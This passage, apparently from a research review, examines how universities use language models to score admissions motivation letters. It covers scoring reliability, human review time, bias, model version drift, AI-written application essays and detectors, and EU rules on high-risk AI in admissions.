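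Even so, a gap of four points can move an applicant from the coordinator's medium group to the high group, as when GPT-5.2 gives a statement 9 and another model gives it 13. The coordinator worked down from the highest scores and so reached these doubtful cases late.

The smaller gap among strong statements is only partly reassuring. In the British marking study described earlier, Corsi and colleagues found that three models from different companies agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, the university where they matched human marks least well. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. GPT-5.2 and the two related models come from one company, so they may share even more of their mistakes.

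Only a comparison with human scores could settle this, and Aggarwal and colleagues say they made none beyond informal checks. The match on the coordinator's examples is weak evidence, because staff had revised the instructions until the model scored those examples correctly. A fair test would need statements that staff hadn't used to write the instructions. The coordinator could score 100 of them without seeing the model's scores, which would take under seven hours at four minutes each.

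### Twelve seconds per statement

Aggarwal and colleagues call human review non-negotiable and stress that the model didn't shortlist anyone. One coordinator went through the results in order of total score, marked promising applicants on the selection system and applied the office's usual criteria. This took about four hours:

$$\frac{4 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{1{,}200 \text{ statements}} = 12 \text{ seconds per statement.}$$

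The model itself took longer. The statements ran from about 500 to 2,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need two to eight minutes for each and could read only about 50 words in 12 seconds. Each statement also came with six scores and six rationales, so 12 seconds allows two seconds per score.

The coordinator probably didn't divide the time evenly. If the top 150 statements got 80 seconds each, the other 1,050 got just over two seconds each. In that case a person looked quite carefully at the top statements, and the model in effect rejected most of the rest.

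Aggarwal and colleagues reply that the quotations make checking quick, because the coordinator can compare the quoted passage with the score without rereading the whole statement. They consider this the most valuable feature of the design. It's a good answer for only some mistakes.

| Mistake | Would a glance at the quotation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The quoted passage doesn't support the score | Yes |
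| The model made up the quotation | Only if someone looks for it in the statement |
| The model missed a better passage | No |
| The rubric undervalues what the applicant did | No |
| The model scores a whole group of applicants slightly low | No |

A simple program could catch invented quotations by searching each statement for the quoted words. Missed passages are harder to catch, and they mostly hurt applicants with low scores. If the model gives someone 0 because the statement "does not mention a challenge", it cannot prove this with a quotation. The coordinator would have to read the whole statement to check, and a statement with several such zeros is near the bottom of the list.

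It is also unclear how much work the system saved. The old process took several weeks, but not all of that time was spent reading, and Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how many hours the reading took. At four minutes per statement, reading every statement once would take 80 hours, so the system probably saved a lot of work. But much of that saving came from people no longer reading most of the statements.

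They also make the fair point that human graders are inconsistent, and that the right question is whether the model and coordinator together are at least as fair as the old team. Nobody can answer that yet, because no one has compared the two sets of scores or checked the model's scores across groups of applicants. The paper lists both checks as future work.

### How well models match human raters elsewhere

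*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Among the 38 for which it records quadratic weighted kappa, the values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Many were below the 0.70 minimum that testing organisations prefer before they let a machine score essays. Results also varied widely within single studies. In one, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays.

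Agreement tended to be higher when researchers gave the model a detailed rubric and scored examples, as Purdue did, though Li and colleagues caution that this is only a pattern across very different studies. When Corsi and colleagues tested the effect of the rubric directly, giving models the university's full rubric helped none of the three and increased one model's average error by 1.3 marks out of 100. However, those rubrics were the kind universities write for staff, while Purdue had rewritten its own for the model.

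The synthesis is also ageing, since about half of its studies used GPT-4 and a third used the even older GPT-3.5. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* includes a test of newer Anthropic models on 50 American school essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a kappa of 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.73, about the same as the 0.745 between two human raters on the full collection. With only 50 essays, the uncertainty range for Fable is wide, from 0.59 to 0.85, but the result suggests that even without training on human scores, the best current models can score school essays about as well as people do.

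Almost none of this research concerns texts written to apply for a place. Of the 65 studies, 55 used language-learning tasks such as test essays. Grant applications are closer in purpose to motivation letters, since they also make a case for future work. Thelwall and colleagues had Gemma 3, a fairly small open model from Google, score grant applications. Its scores correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, while reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 with each other.

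By the square-root rule from the first section, a perfect measure of the reviewers' shared view would correlate at about 0.49 with any one of them, so the model has more room to improve than a comparison with a single reviewer may suggest. A stronger model might get closer to that figure. The low agreement between reviewers also suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the task, and a university shouldn't expect results from school essays to carry over to motivation letters.

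### Severity and halo in machine readers

Human readers differ in severity and are prone to halo effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether language models have the same faults. Twelve models from four companies each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on the 0–1,000 scale of the country's university entrance exam. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays.

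The table shows five of the models on the Brazilian essays. A negative gap means that the model scored lower than people did.

| Model | Average gap from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The correlations are almost the same, but the most lenient and the most severe model differed by 219 points on average. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the task, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

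Severity did little harm at Purdue, where one model scored everyone and the coordinator used the order of the scores. With a fixed pass mark of 600, however, the severe but cheap Nova Lite failed many essays that people had passed, and these made up 56% of all the Brazilian essays. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how far the model's scores fell below human scores on average, and added that difference to the model's scores. This cut the wrongly failed essays to 10% of the total, but 16% now passed when they should have failed. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, because the difference between the model's scores and human scores varied from essay to essay.

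Scoring the same essay repeatedly and averaging the results doesn't solve this. Corsi and colleagues had their models mark 165 assignments five times each, and the marks barely changed. Sunkavalli likewise found that one run was enough for most models, because another would give nearly the same score. So current models, on fixed settings, are largely free of the inconsistency of earlier ones, but they can still give the same wrong score each time.

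The evidence on halo, where one impression colours a rater's separate scores, is more favourable to machines. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same American essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. An earlier comparison suggested that models show at least as much halo as trained people, but it used Brazilian essays for the models and American ones for the people. The same-essay result depends heavily on the method of calculation, so the safest conclusion is that nobody has shown models to be worse than people in this respect.

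Halo is also easier to reduce in a machine than in a human reader. When six of the cheaper models scored each quality in a separate request, the usual measure of halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Purdue asked for all six scores at once, so a vivid story about a childhood telescope could have raised an applicant's score for problem solving as well as for motivation. Making six separate requests per statement would have cost at most about $150 in total.

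### New versions of the same model

A university that rehires last year's readers can expect roughly the same standards, but a new version of a model may score essays differently from the old one. Sunkavalli compared scores for the same essays before and after five version changes.

| Change | Shift in average score (0–1,000 scale) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
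| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

On Purdue's scale, a shift as large as Sonnet's 133-point fall would be about 2.4 points out of 18. An unchanged statement that scored 13 one year would score 10.6 the next. The shifts went in both directions even within one family of models, so a university can't predict them. Newer versions aren't always better at the task. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the open model GLM-5.2 had a kappa of 0.60 with human raters, and its successor GLM-5.3 had 0.50.

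These changes were between named versions, so a careful customer can anticipate them. A provider could also alter a model without changing its name. To detect this, Sunkavalli sent every model the same 12 essays at intervals during the study. The checks found no hidden changes, but they did find that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable partway through because its provider had restricted access to it as an old model. It therefore never scored the English essays. A university could lose access to its model in the same way in the middle of an admissions season.

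Purdue scored everyone in one overnight run, which avoids the problem within a single year. Universities that assess applications as they arrive face a greater risk, because applicants before and after a model change would face different standards. Aggarwal and colleagues report that staff had to revisit their scored examples whenever they changed models.

Checking regularly for such shifts is cheap. In Sunkavalli's simulations, scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts. Detecting the small shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. At two cents per statement, scoring 100 essays with both versions would cost Purdue about $4.

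### Income and background

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) found that four small open models favored poorer applicants, contrary to the common worry that machines will mark them down. They created 30,000 fictional applicants whose grades, test scores, activities and family circumstances were related roughly as they are among real American applicants. They then had each model act as an admissions officer at 60 colleges and decide whom to admit.

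Moving up one quintile in academic performance multiplied the odds of admission by about 2.5 to 3.8, depending on the model. Qualifying for an application fee waiver, a sign of low income, multiplied them by 1.9 to 5.9, and being the first in the family to go to college also raised them substantially. At highly selective colleges, Gemma 2 admitted 27% of the academically strongest applicants from the poorest quintile, more than four times the rate for equally strong applicants from the richest quintile.

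Explicit labels of disadvantage, such as "first-generation", helped applicants, but the models slightly preferred those from richer postcodes and private schools. A motivation letter may contain only indirect clues to disadvantage. Nghiem and colleagues used no essays, so we can only guess that an applicant might benefit from writing that nobody in her family went to university, but not from just describing her evening shifts.

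The study is more directly relevant to Purdue's requirement that the model explain its scores. In part of the experiment, the models had to justify each decision in up to five sentences, which changed some of the decisions. Llama 3.1 rejected nearly everyone when it gave only a verdict, but admitted plausible numbers when it also gave reasons. Gemma and Mistral became stricter, and Qwen became slightly more lenient.

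Nghiem and colleagues say in their summary that explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants. But in their statistical model, fee waivers and first-generation status had smaller effects overall when the language models had to explain their decisions. The explanations did mention first-generation status in 67% of the cases the researchers examined, and sometimes used hardship to justify admitting a weak candidate.

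They also warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. A quotation in Purdue's spreadsheet could be genuine and relevant without being the reason for the score. A better way to test whether a fact about an applicant affects the score is to change that fact and score the statement again, as Collier did with the St George's program.

These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading ones, and they differed a lot from each other. Mistral admitted over 40% of applicants to colleges that actually accept fewer than 15%. The results are therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5.2 would treat anyone. But they show that a model can favour a group without being told to, and that the favoured group may not be the one people expect.

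### Confident and non-native English

There is evidence that style alone can change a machine's score, though it comes from the review of scientific papers rather than admissions. *Style over Substance?*, the comparison of machine and human reviewers described earlier, also used a language model to rewrite each of the 504 papers in a confident and a hesitant style while keeping the content the same. Six models then reviewed both versions.

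All six models gave the higher score to the confident version of a paper more often than to the hesitant one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7, although ties were common. The effect was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their hesitant one. Adding hedges such as "may" and "appears" to confident papers lowered their scores with all three models used in that test.

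The effect could be weaker or stronger in admissions, because letters make claims about a person, while papers make claims about evidence. But applicants also choose between "I hope to contribute to" and "I will contribute to", and teachers or parents coach some of them to sound confident. Human readers may have the same weakness. The researchers cite a simulated peer review in which writing style was modestly associated with people's recommendations.

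Non-native English had little effect in the same experiment. The researchers rewrote the papers with vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native or non-native academic writers, and no model had a statistically significant preference. But both versions were grammatically correct and of publishable quality, so the experiment didn't test how models treat an applicant who makes mistakes.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more reason for concern. It reports that the open model Qwen 2.5 consistently gave essays with informal language or non-native phrasing lower scores than people did. In mathematics, most answers got nearly full marks regardless of phrasing.

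In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) had a model score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants. The model had learned from 480 human-scored essays on other questions. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to native speakers of European languages than to native speakers of East Asian languages.

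Some of this gap may reflect differences in essay quality rather than bias. The bands are wide, with the medium one covering scores from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5. People had put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so a typical medium essay by a German speaker could be better than one by a Japanese speaker. The public data don't include the exact human scores, which would show how much of the gap remains between essays that people scored the same.

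Purdue's rubric gives no points for English, so any penalty for language errors there would be a mistake. A university that wants applicants to write correct English may decide that some penalty is fair. Staff could check for a penalty by correcting the grammar in 200 statements without changing the content, then comparing the model's scores for both versions. At Purdue's prices, the scoring would cost about $8.

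## Letters written with AI and what they do to scoring

Many applicants now have a chatbot correct their English or write the whole letter. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the effects. It analyses 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy. Applicants each wrote roughly five essays of 250 to 500 words, on topics such as why they wanted to attend and how they planned to serve the public, so the essays were effectively motivation letters.

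The applications date from 2020 to 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a day before that year's deadline, so the data cover three rounds from before chatbots were common and three from after. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI.

### How many applicants use AI

To find out who had used it anyway, the researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) describes one method such detectors use, which measures how predictable each word is from the words before it and how much the sentences vary in length and structure. Chatbots tend to choose more predictable words and vary their sentences less than people do.

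GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human-written, AI-written or a mixture, and gives a confidence level for its classification. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as AI-written only when GPTZero classified it that way with high confidence. The last column of the table uses a looser rule, which also counts mixed essays and lower-confidence classifications.

| Year | Essays judged AI-written | Applicants with at least one | Applicants with at least one, looser rule |
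|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 2022 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| 2023 | 9.0% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| 2024 | 21.9% | 45.1% | 65.9% |
| 2025 | 29.4% | 56.1% | 75.6% |

The first three rows show how often the detector wrongly flags human writing, since almost nobody had a chatbot then. The error rate is higher for applicants than for essays because each applicant submits about five essays, and any one of them could be wrongly flagged. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of essays, it will flag about 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5%, of honest applicants.

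By 2025, a majority of applicants had submitted at least one essay that was mainly AI-written, despite the ban. With Pangram, a rival detector, the share was 46%. The true figure could well be higher than either estimate, because companies tune their detectors to avoid false accusations, which lets some AI text through. The strict rule also excludes essays that a chatbot only partly wrote. Isley and colleagues couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detector missed, because nobody knows for certain which applicants used AI.

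Applicants with low scores on the verbal part of the GRE used AI about as often as those with high scores. But 69% of international applicants submitted an AI-written essay in 2025, compared with 39% of domestic applicants.

Medical applicants seem to have started using AI at a similar rate. Spies and colleagues ran GPTZero on 6,000 essays sent to an American medical school. In the 2023–24 cycle, 12.3% of the main personal essays looked more likely than not to involve AI, compared with 2.7% two years earlier. This increase of 9.6 percentage points is close to the 9% of essays Isley and colleagues found in 2023. Signs of AI were more common in the extra essays the school required, which applicants usually write in less time.

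A detector accurate enough to estimate how many essays were written with AI may still be too inaccurate to judge individual applicants. Virginia Tech receives about 230,500 short essays a year. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of them, between 230 and 690 human-written essays would be labeled as AI-written. The error rate might be higher for answers of no more than 120 words.

Detection errors may also affect some applicants more than others. Spies and colleagues found that a detector rated essays by applicants who needed a visa as less human, but they couldn't tell whether these applicants used more AI or the detector misclassified their English. Isley and colleagues found no higher error rate for international applicants in essays written before ChatGPT, which is reassuring about the detector they used. But those applicants had never read much AI text, and someone who has used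 chatbots for years may have picked up some of their writing habits. Spies and colleagues advise schools not to run detectors on individual applications.

### Better grammar, slightly better content

Isley and colleagues then measured whether the essays had improved. A language model, GPT-5-mini, scored each one from 1 to 5 on seven qualities:

- grammar, style and clarity, which the researchers call mechanical
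- how well the essay answers the question, voice, commitment to public service, and leadership, which they call substantive.

To combine the seven scores into one, the researchers had five of the programme's admissions officers rate up to 100 essays each on a six-point scale. They then chose the weights that made the combined score match the officers' ratings as closely as possible. Answering the question got the largest weight and leadership the smallest. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average rating of each essay. That figure is probably a little high, because they measured it on the same ratings they had used to set the weights.

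Essay quality rose sharply after 2022, mostly through better grammar, style and clarity. By 2025 these gains were about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. The gains remained after the researchers allowed for changes in who applied. The essays' content improved less, and some of that improvement began before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the cause.

Whether this counts as progress depends on what the programme wants to learn. An applicant from Jakarta with a good plan for public transport no longer loses points for her prepositions, but her letter also no longer provides much evidence of whether she can write a clear memo on her own.

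### The penalty for AI-written essays

In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission, even though these essays were better. Because people who use AI may differ from other applicants, the researchers adjusted for about 400 facts about each applicant, including grades, work experience and the strength of their recommendations. This lowered the estimated reduction to 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points in total for the average AI user, who submitted 2.32 such essays.

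The method is called double machine learning. One model uses the 400 facts to predict how many AI-written essays an applicant will submit, and another uses the same facts to predict whether the applicant will get in. The researchers then compare the errors of the two predictions. Suppose the models predict that a group of applicants will submit one AI-written essay each and that 20% will get in, but the applicants submit three each and only 17% get in. The two extra essays are associated with a drop of three percentage points in the admission rate, or 1.5 points per essay.

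This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than it may seem. The margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 points, and the estimate for 2023 alone isn't statistically significant. There is no estimate for 2025, because the programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results. More importantly, the adjustment removed four-fifths of the original 7.7 points, and facts missing from the files may well explain some of the rest. A half-hearted applicant, for example, might be more likely both to use a chatbot and to give vague answers, and readers could reject the application for those answers without suspecting AI.

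When Isley and colleagues also adjusted for essay quality, the loss rose to 2.6 points per essay. They interpret this as a sign that the higher quality of AI-written essays hides part of the penalty. But AI use itself affects essay quality, so the adjustment compares applicants who used a chatbot with applicants who wrote equally well without one. Those who wrote without one may be stronger applicants in ways that the files don't record.

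### What admissions officers notice

Readers can penalise AI-written essays only if they recognise them, and the programme didn't use a detector. The five officers who rated the essays therefore also guessed, on a six-point scale, whether a person or AI had written each one. GPTZero had classed half of the 100 essays as human-written and half as AI-written, and the researchers had matched the two groups so that their authors had similar backgrounds.

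The officers' guesses had an AUC of 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen AI-written essay would get a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen human-written one 70% of the time, with ties counted as half. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating, so some of the others must have done better than 0.70 suggests. The labels for which essays counted as AI-written came from GPTZero, not from the applicants.

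Of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written, 68% were. Of those they thought were probably human-written, 70% were. These figures imply that officers suspected about 72% of the AI-written essays and 33% of the human-written ones. In a real pool, where fewer than half of the essays are AI-written, the same habits would produce mostly false suspicions. Take 1,000 essays, of which 220 are AI-written, roughly the share in 2024:

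| | Number | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 220 | 158 |
| Human-written | 780 | 257 |

About 62% of the suspected essays would be written by people. Nobody asks officers to guess during ordinary reading, so they may suspect fewer essays than they did in the experiment, but the low share of AI-written essays would still make their suspicions less reliable.

Each step up the suspicion scale went with a drop of about 0.11 points in an officer's quality rating, after adjustment for the model's quality scores and facts about the applicant. From "very likely human" to "very likely AI", the drop is about half a point on a six-point scale. Whether the essay really was AI-written made no detectable difference. So if suspicion causes the lower marks, an applicant whose own style sounds like a chatbot loses as much as one who used a chatbot. But officers may instead have found an essay dull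 first and then guessed that a machine had written it.

The model-based scores were lower for these essays too, but not as low as the officers' ratings. Some of this gap is by design. The researchers left out the 22 ratings marked "very likely AI" when they set the weights because they wanted a measure of quality unaffected by the officers' suspicions.

Other evidence on how readers respond is mixed. Spies and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers couldn't tell AI-written medical school essays from human ones and scored the AI-written ones slightly higher. In their own data, the detector's rating of the main essay wasn't significantly linked to interviews or acceptances. Applicants whose essays the detector rated fully human had 1.6 times the odds of an interview of those whose essays it rated fully AI-written (95% interval 0.87 to 3.02). This doesn't contradict the penalty at the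 policy programme, because with only 815 applicants, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate penalty.

### Poorer applicants

A larger study suggests that the disadvantages may fall more heavily on lower-income applicants. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee and colleagues examined 81,663 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university from 2019–20 to 2023–24, using application fee waivers as a sign of low income.

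The researchers estimated the share of AI text in each essay by comparing its wording with essays from before ChatGPT and essays they had generated with GPT-4o. In 2023–24 the average estimate was 10.2% for applicants with a fee waiver and 8.0% for the others. Heavy use, which the researchers defined as more than 13% of the text, was also more common among those with a waiver (22.7% against 18.7%). Applicants who can't afford an essay coach may be using a chatbot instead.

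The method also gave average estimates of 3% to 5% for essays written before ChatGPT, so a low estimate for an individual essay means very little. Differences between groups are more trustworthy than the estimates themselves. Spies and colleagues found no link between AI use and family background among medical applicants.

Higher estimates of AI use were associated with lower chances of admission for all applicants, but more so for those with a fee waiver. For an essay at the 13% threshold, the odds of a favourable decision were 11% lower for applicants without a waiver and 22% lower for those with one, compared with similar applicants whose essays showed no AI use. Favourable decisions included places on the waiting list.

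"Twice the penalty" is accurate for odds, but the loss in percentage points is about the same. Applicants without a waiver succeeded 26.3% of the time and those with one 12.3% of the time. At these rates, an 11% cut in the odds lowers the first group's success rate by about 2.3 points, and a 22% cut lowers the second's by about 2.5. The poorer applicants, those with a waiver, still lose a much larger share of their chances, about a fifth compared with a tenth for the others.

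Lee and colleagues suggest that poorer applicants may edit the chatbot's text less, or that readers may be more suspicious of polished prose when it seems out of place with the rest of the file. Measured differences in style, such as vocabulary and sentence length, explained only about 7% of the gap between the groups.

The gap in success rates between the two groups also grew, from 10.7 percentage points before ChatGPT to 14.0 points in 2023–24. Lee and colleagues don't claim that AI widened the gap, and they think the end of pandemic-era policies on test scores is a likelier cause. When they compared each year with the next, the gap widened significantly only between the 2022 and 2023 cycles. ChatGPT appeared a month before the main deadline for the 2023 cycle, and estimated AI use hadn't yet risen. Between 2023 and 2024, when AI use jumped, the gap didn't change once they controlled for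 other factors.

### Whose style the models imitate

An applicant who relies on a chatbot takes on its style. Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony*, compared more than 150,000 real application essays with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to the same questions. They used the dictionary program LIWC to count features such as verbs, articles and long words. The models' essays used more long words than the applicants' and varied much less from one another on many features.

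When the researchers compared one feature at a time, the AI essays were closest to those of men with college-educated parents from neighbourhoods where poorer people tend to have richer friends. The result for gender was less consistent than the result for parents and neighbourhoods. When the researchers compared many features at once, the AI essays were often closer to women's.

Describing the applicant to the chatbot doesn't seem to make its essays much more like human ones. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025), in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*, found that AI essays remained distinct from human ones even when the model was given the applicant's demographic background. These experiments used older models and unedited text, so applicants who use a newer model or rewrite a draft in their own words may produce less uniform letters.

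Essays have become more alike in practice too. At the engineering university, essays by richer and poorer applicants used to differ in word length, variety of vocabulary and complexity, as did those by successful and rejected applicants, to a smaller extent. Lee and colleagues found that most of these differences had gone by 2024. Some of the convergence may come from coaching or shared online advice, but it sped up after 2023.

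### What this means for machine readers

Screening programs that score style are the most vulnerable to letters written with AI. Chapel Hill's program rewards vocabulary, grammar and sentence variety, which a chatbot can supply in seconds. If most applicants use a chatbot, most will get similar, high scores, and the remaining differences will partly reflect who obeyed a ban on AI.

The loss of polish as a signal isn't entirely bad. In the earlier example of a single reader, 30 of every 100 units of variation in the scores came from the quality the university wants, 10 from polish that applicants had paid for, and 60 from scatter. Suppose chatbots give everyone the same polish, so that the 10 units disappear:

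| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 100 | 90 |
| Reliability | 40/100 = 0.40 | 30/90 = 0.33 |
| Share from the wanted quality | 30% | 33% |

Readers now agree less, yet the scores have become a slightly better measure of what the university wants. A university that checked only reliability would think the scores had got worse. The benefit depends on all applicants having the same help. If only half of them use a chatbot, polish still varies, but the differences mainly reflect who used one. If the university did want to measure writing skill, the letters no longer provide evidence of it.

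A model trained on older letters also has to score a kind of text that its training data did not include. The 2025 reanalysis of the California essays by Alvero and colleagues suggests how badly such a model can perform. The researchers trained models on human-written essays to predict facts about the applicant, then applied those models to essays generated by four language models.

| Author | Labelled as having college-educated parents | Labelled as privately schooled | Labelled as having below-median grades |
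|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants (true figures) | 51% | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 90% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 61% | 93% |
| Mistral Small | 74% | 84% | 61% |

A chatbot has no parents, school or grades, so none of these labels can be right. They are based on patterns in human writing that may not hold for a chatbot's text. Real applicants with educated parents might use longer words because of how they learned to write, but a chatbot uses long words for everyone. The labels also depend heavily on the chatbot. Nearly all of Claude 3 Haiku's essays were labeled as the work of students with low grades, while GPT-4o's were split evenly. A machine reader trained to score leadership or motivation could make similar mistakes, and an applicant's score might then depend on which chatbot they used.

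Lira and colleagues' models were trained on essays from 2008 and 2009, so this problem would fully affect them. Virginia Tech's system was trained on seven recent years of essays, which probably include a growing share of AI-written ones. That should help it recognise the new style, but if staff marked down essays that sounded like AI, the system will have learned to do the same. At the policy programme, this would count against international applicants most often, including those who wrote every word themselves. To check for such problems, a university could have people score a fresh sample of letters each year and measure the machine's errors separately for letters that a detector classifies as human-written and as AI-written.

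A general-purpose language model that hasn't learned from staff scores may make the opposite error and favor machine-written letters. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models preferred the machine-written version more often than people did. Nobody seems to have shown the same for motivation letters. If it does hold for them, a coordinator using a system like Purdue's who starts from the model's highest scores might see mainly letters that another model wrote.

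Applicants may also change what they write about if they know a machine will score their letters. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional than people who expected a human assessor. An applicant to a nursing degree might leave out how she felt when she looked after her grandfather, although a human reader would want to know. Since universities ought to disclose machine scoring, they should expect some of this and tell applicants the scoring criteria. Some applicants will also try to game the scoring.

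### What universities do instead

One response is to keep the letter but stop scoring it. Duke University in North Carolina stopped giving essays numerical scores in the 2023–24 admissions cycle, partly because it no longer assumed that an essay showed the applicant's own writing ability. Staff still read the essays to learn about the applicant. Dropping the score removes a number that had become hard to interpret, but a reader who suspects AI use may still think less of the applicant.

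Others have changed the questions. UCAS introduced three for 2026 entry, which may make answers easier to compare but do little to prevent AI use, since a chatbot can answer three questions as easily as one. Lee and colleagues suggest asking for specific experiences and reflection, which they think language models imitate less convincingly. Spies and colleagues want medical schools to consider whether they need so many extra essays.

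Universities can also permit applicants to use AI. The shared application service for American medical schools banned it for the 2024 cycle but allowed it for 2025, as long as the final essay was "a true reflection" of the applicant's own work and experiences. Permitting AI is easier to defend than keeping an unenforced ban that most people ignore, since such a ban mainly disadvantages the applicants who obey it. But admissions officers who mark down suspected AI text may continue to do so after the rules change, so the university would have to inform both officers and applicants.

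South Korea has gone furthest, and its universities stopped using self-introduction letters with the 2024 intake. The government made this decision in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, because of concerns that some families could get far more help than others. If letters are mainly meant to predict grades, the earlier evidence suggests that dropping them loses little. Applicants do lose the chance to explain an illness or a change of school, but a short factual question on the form could preserve most of that.

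A university that still wants to hear applicants explain their reasons can ask them in person. Some have added interviews. At the California Institute of Technology, applicants who submit a research project discuss it on video with an AI interviewer, and faculty members review the recording. Interviews make it harder to pass off someone else's ideas, but they take a lot of time. A 15-minute conversation with each of Virginia Tech's 57,622 applicants would take about 14,400 hours, nearly twice as long as having a person read all their essays once. It would be more practical to interview only borderline applicants, or to have finalists write a short answer under supervision, as McMaster did in 2005.

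## European and American rules on automated admissions

Hardly any laws mention motivation letters, but several cover programs that help decide who gets a university place. Suppose a program scores 9,000 applicants' letters, staff read the 3,000 with the highest scores, and the university rejects the other 6,000 applicants without anyone looking at any part of their applications. In the European Union, this would break data protection law unless the university qualified for one of a few exceptions. In most of the United States, it would probably be legal as long as the program didn't discriminate.

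### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to its use. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems "intended to be used to determine access or admission" to education at any level, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* shows. High-risk systems are legal but come with duties, which Limante (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, divides between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The last column gives examples of what these duties could mean for the 9,000 letters.

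| Who | Duty | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks and ensure accuracy | Compare the scores with careful human scoring |
| Provider | Check the quality of the data | Look for bias in the past scores the program learned from |
| Provider | Assess the system against the rules and register it | Finish this before the first letter arrives |
| Deployer | Train staff and assign people to oversee the system | Make sure someone can overrule a score |
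| Deployer | Keep logs | Be able to trace a rejected applicant's score |
| Deployer, if public | Assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the use | Consider who might lose out before starting |

A university that builds its own program has both sets of duties. A university that gives a general-purpose model a rubric, as Purdue did, probably has both too, because it puts the model to a new, high-risk use. The provider of an admissions system checks its own compliance. Of the uses on this list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor.

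The Act also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. Applicants seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. But the Act doesn't expressly require a person to read every letter, so if no other law applied, the university might be able to keep rejecting 6,000 applicants without anyone reading their letters.

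The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already in use by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private university that started using its program in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as it left the design alone. This gives the university a reason to keep an outdated language model if replacing it counts as a significant change.

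The same amendment makes it easier to test for bias by letting providers and universities use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if no other data would do. They must delete the data afterwards. Without such data, nobody could have properly checked a program like the one in London. The provider of a high-risk system must look for bias, but the amendment doesn't require the university to run its own check.

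Since February 2025 the Act has banned the use in education of systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover a program that looks for enthusiasm in a typed letter, because typed text isn't biometric data, but it could cover an automated interview. Ashley Pallie, the admissions director at the California Institute of Technology, told Gecker that its video interviews help show whether there is "a level of joy" around an applicant's project. Faculty members review those recordings, but a European university couldn't have a program judge joy from an applicant's voice.

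### What counts as preparation

The Act exempts systems on its list that don't materially influence decisions, including those that only perform a "preparatory task". The university in the example might argue that its program only prepares the letters for staff, who make the decisions.

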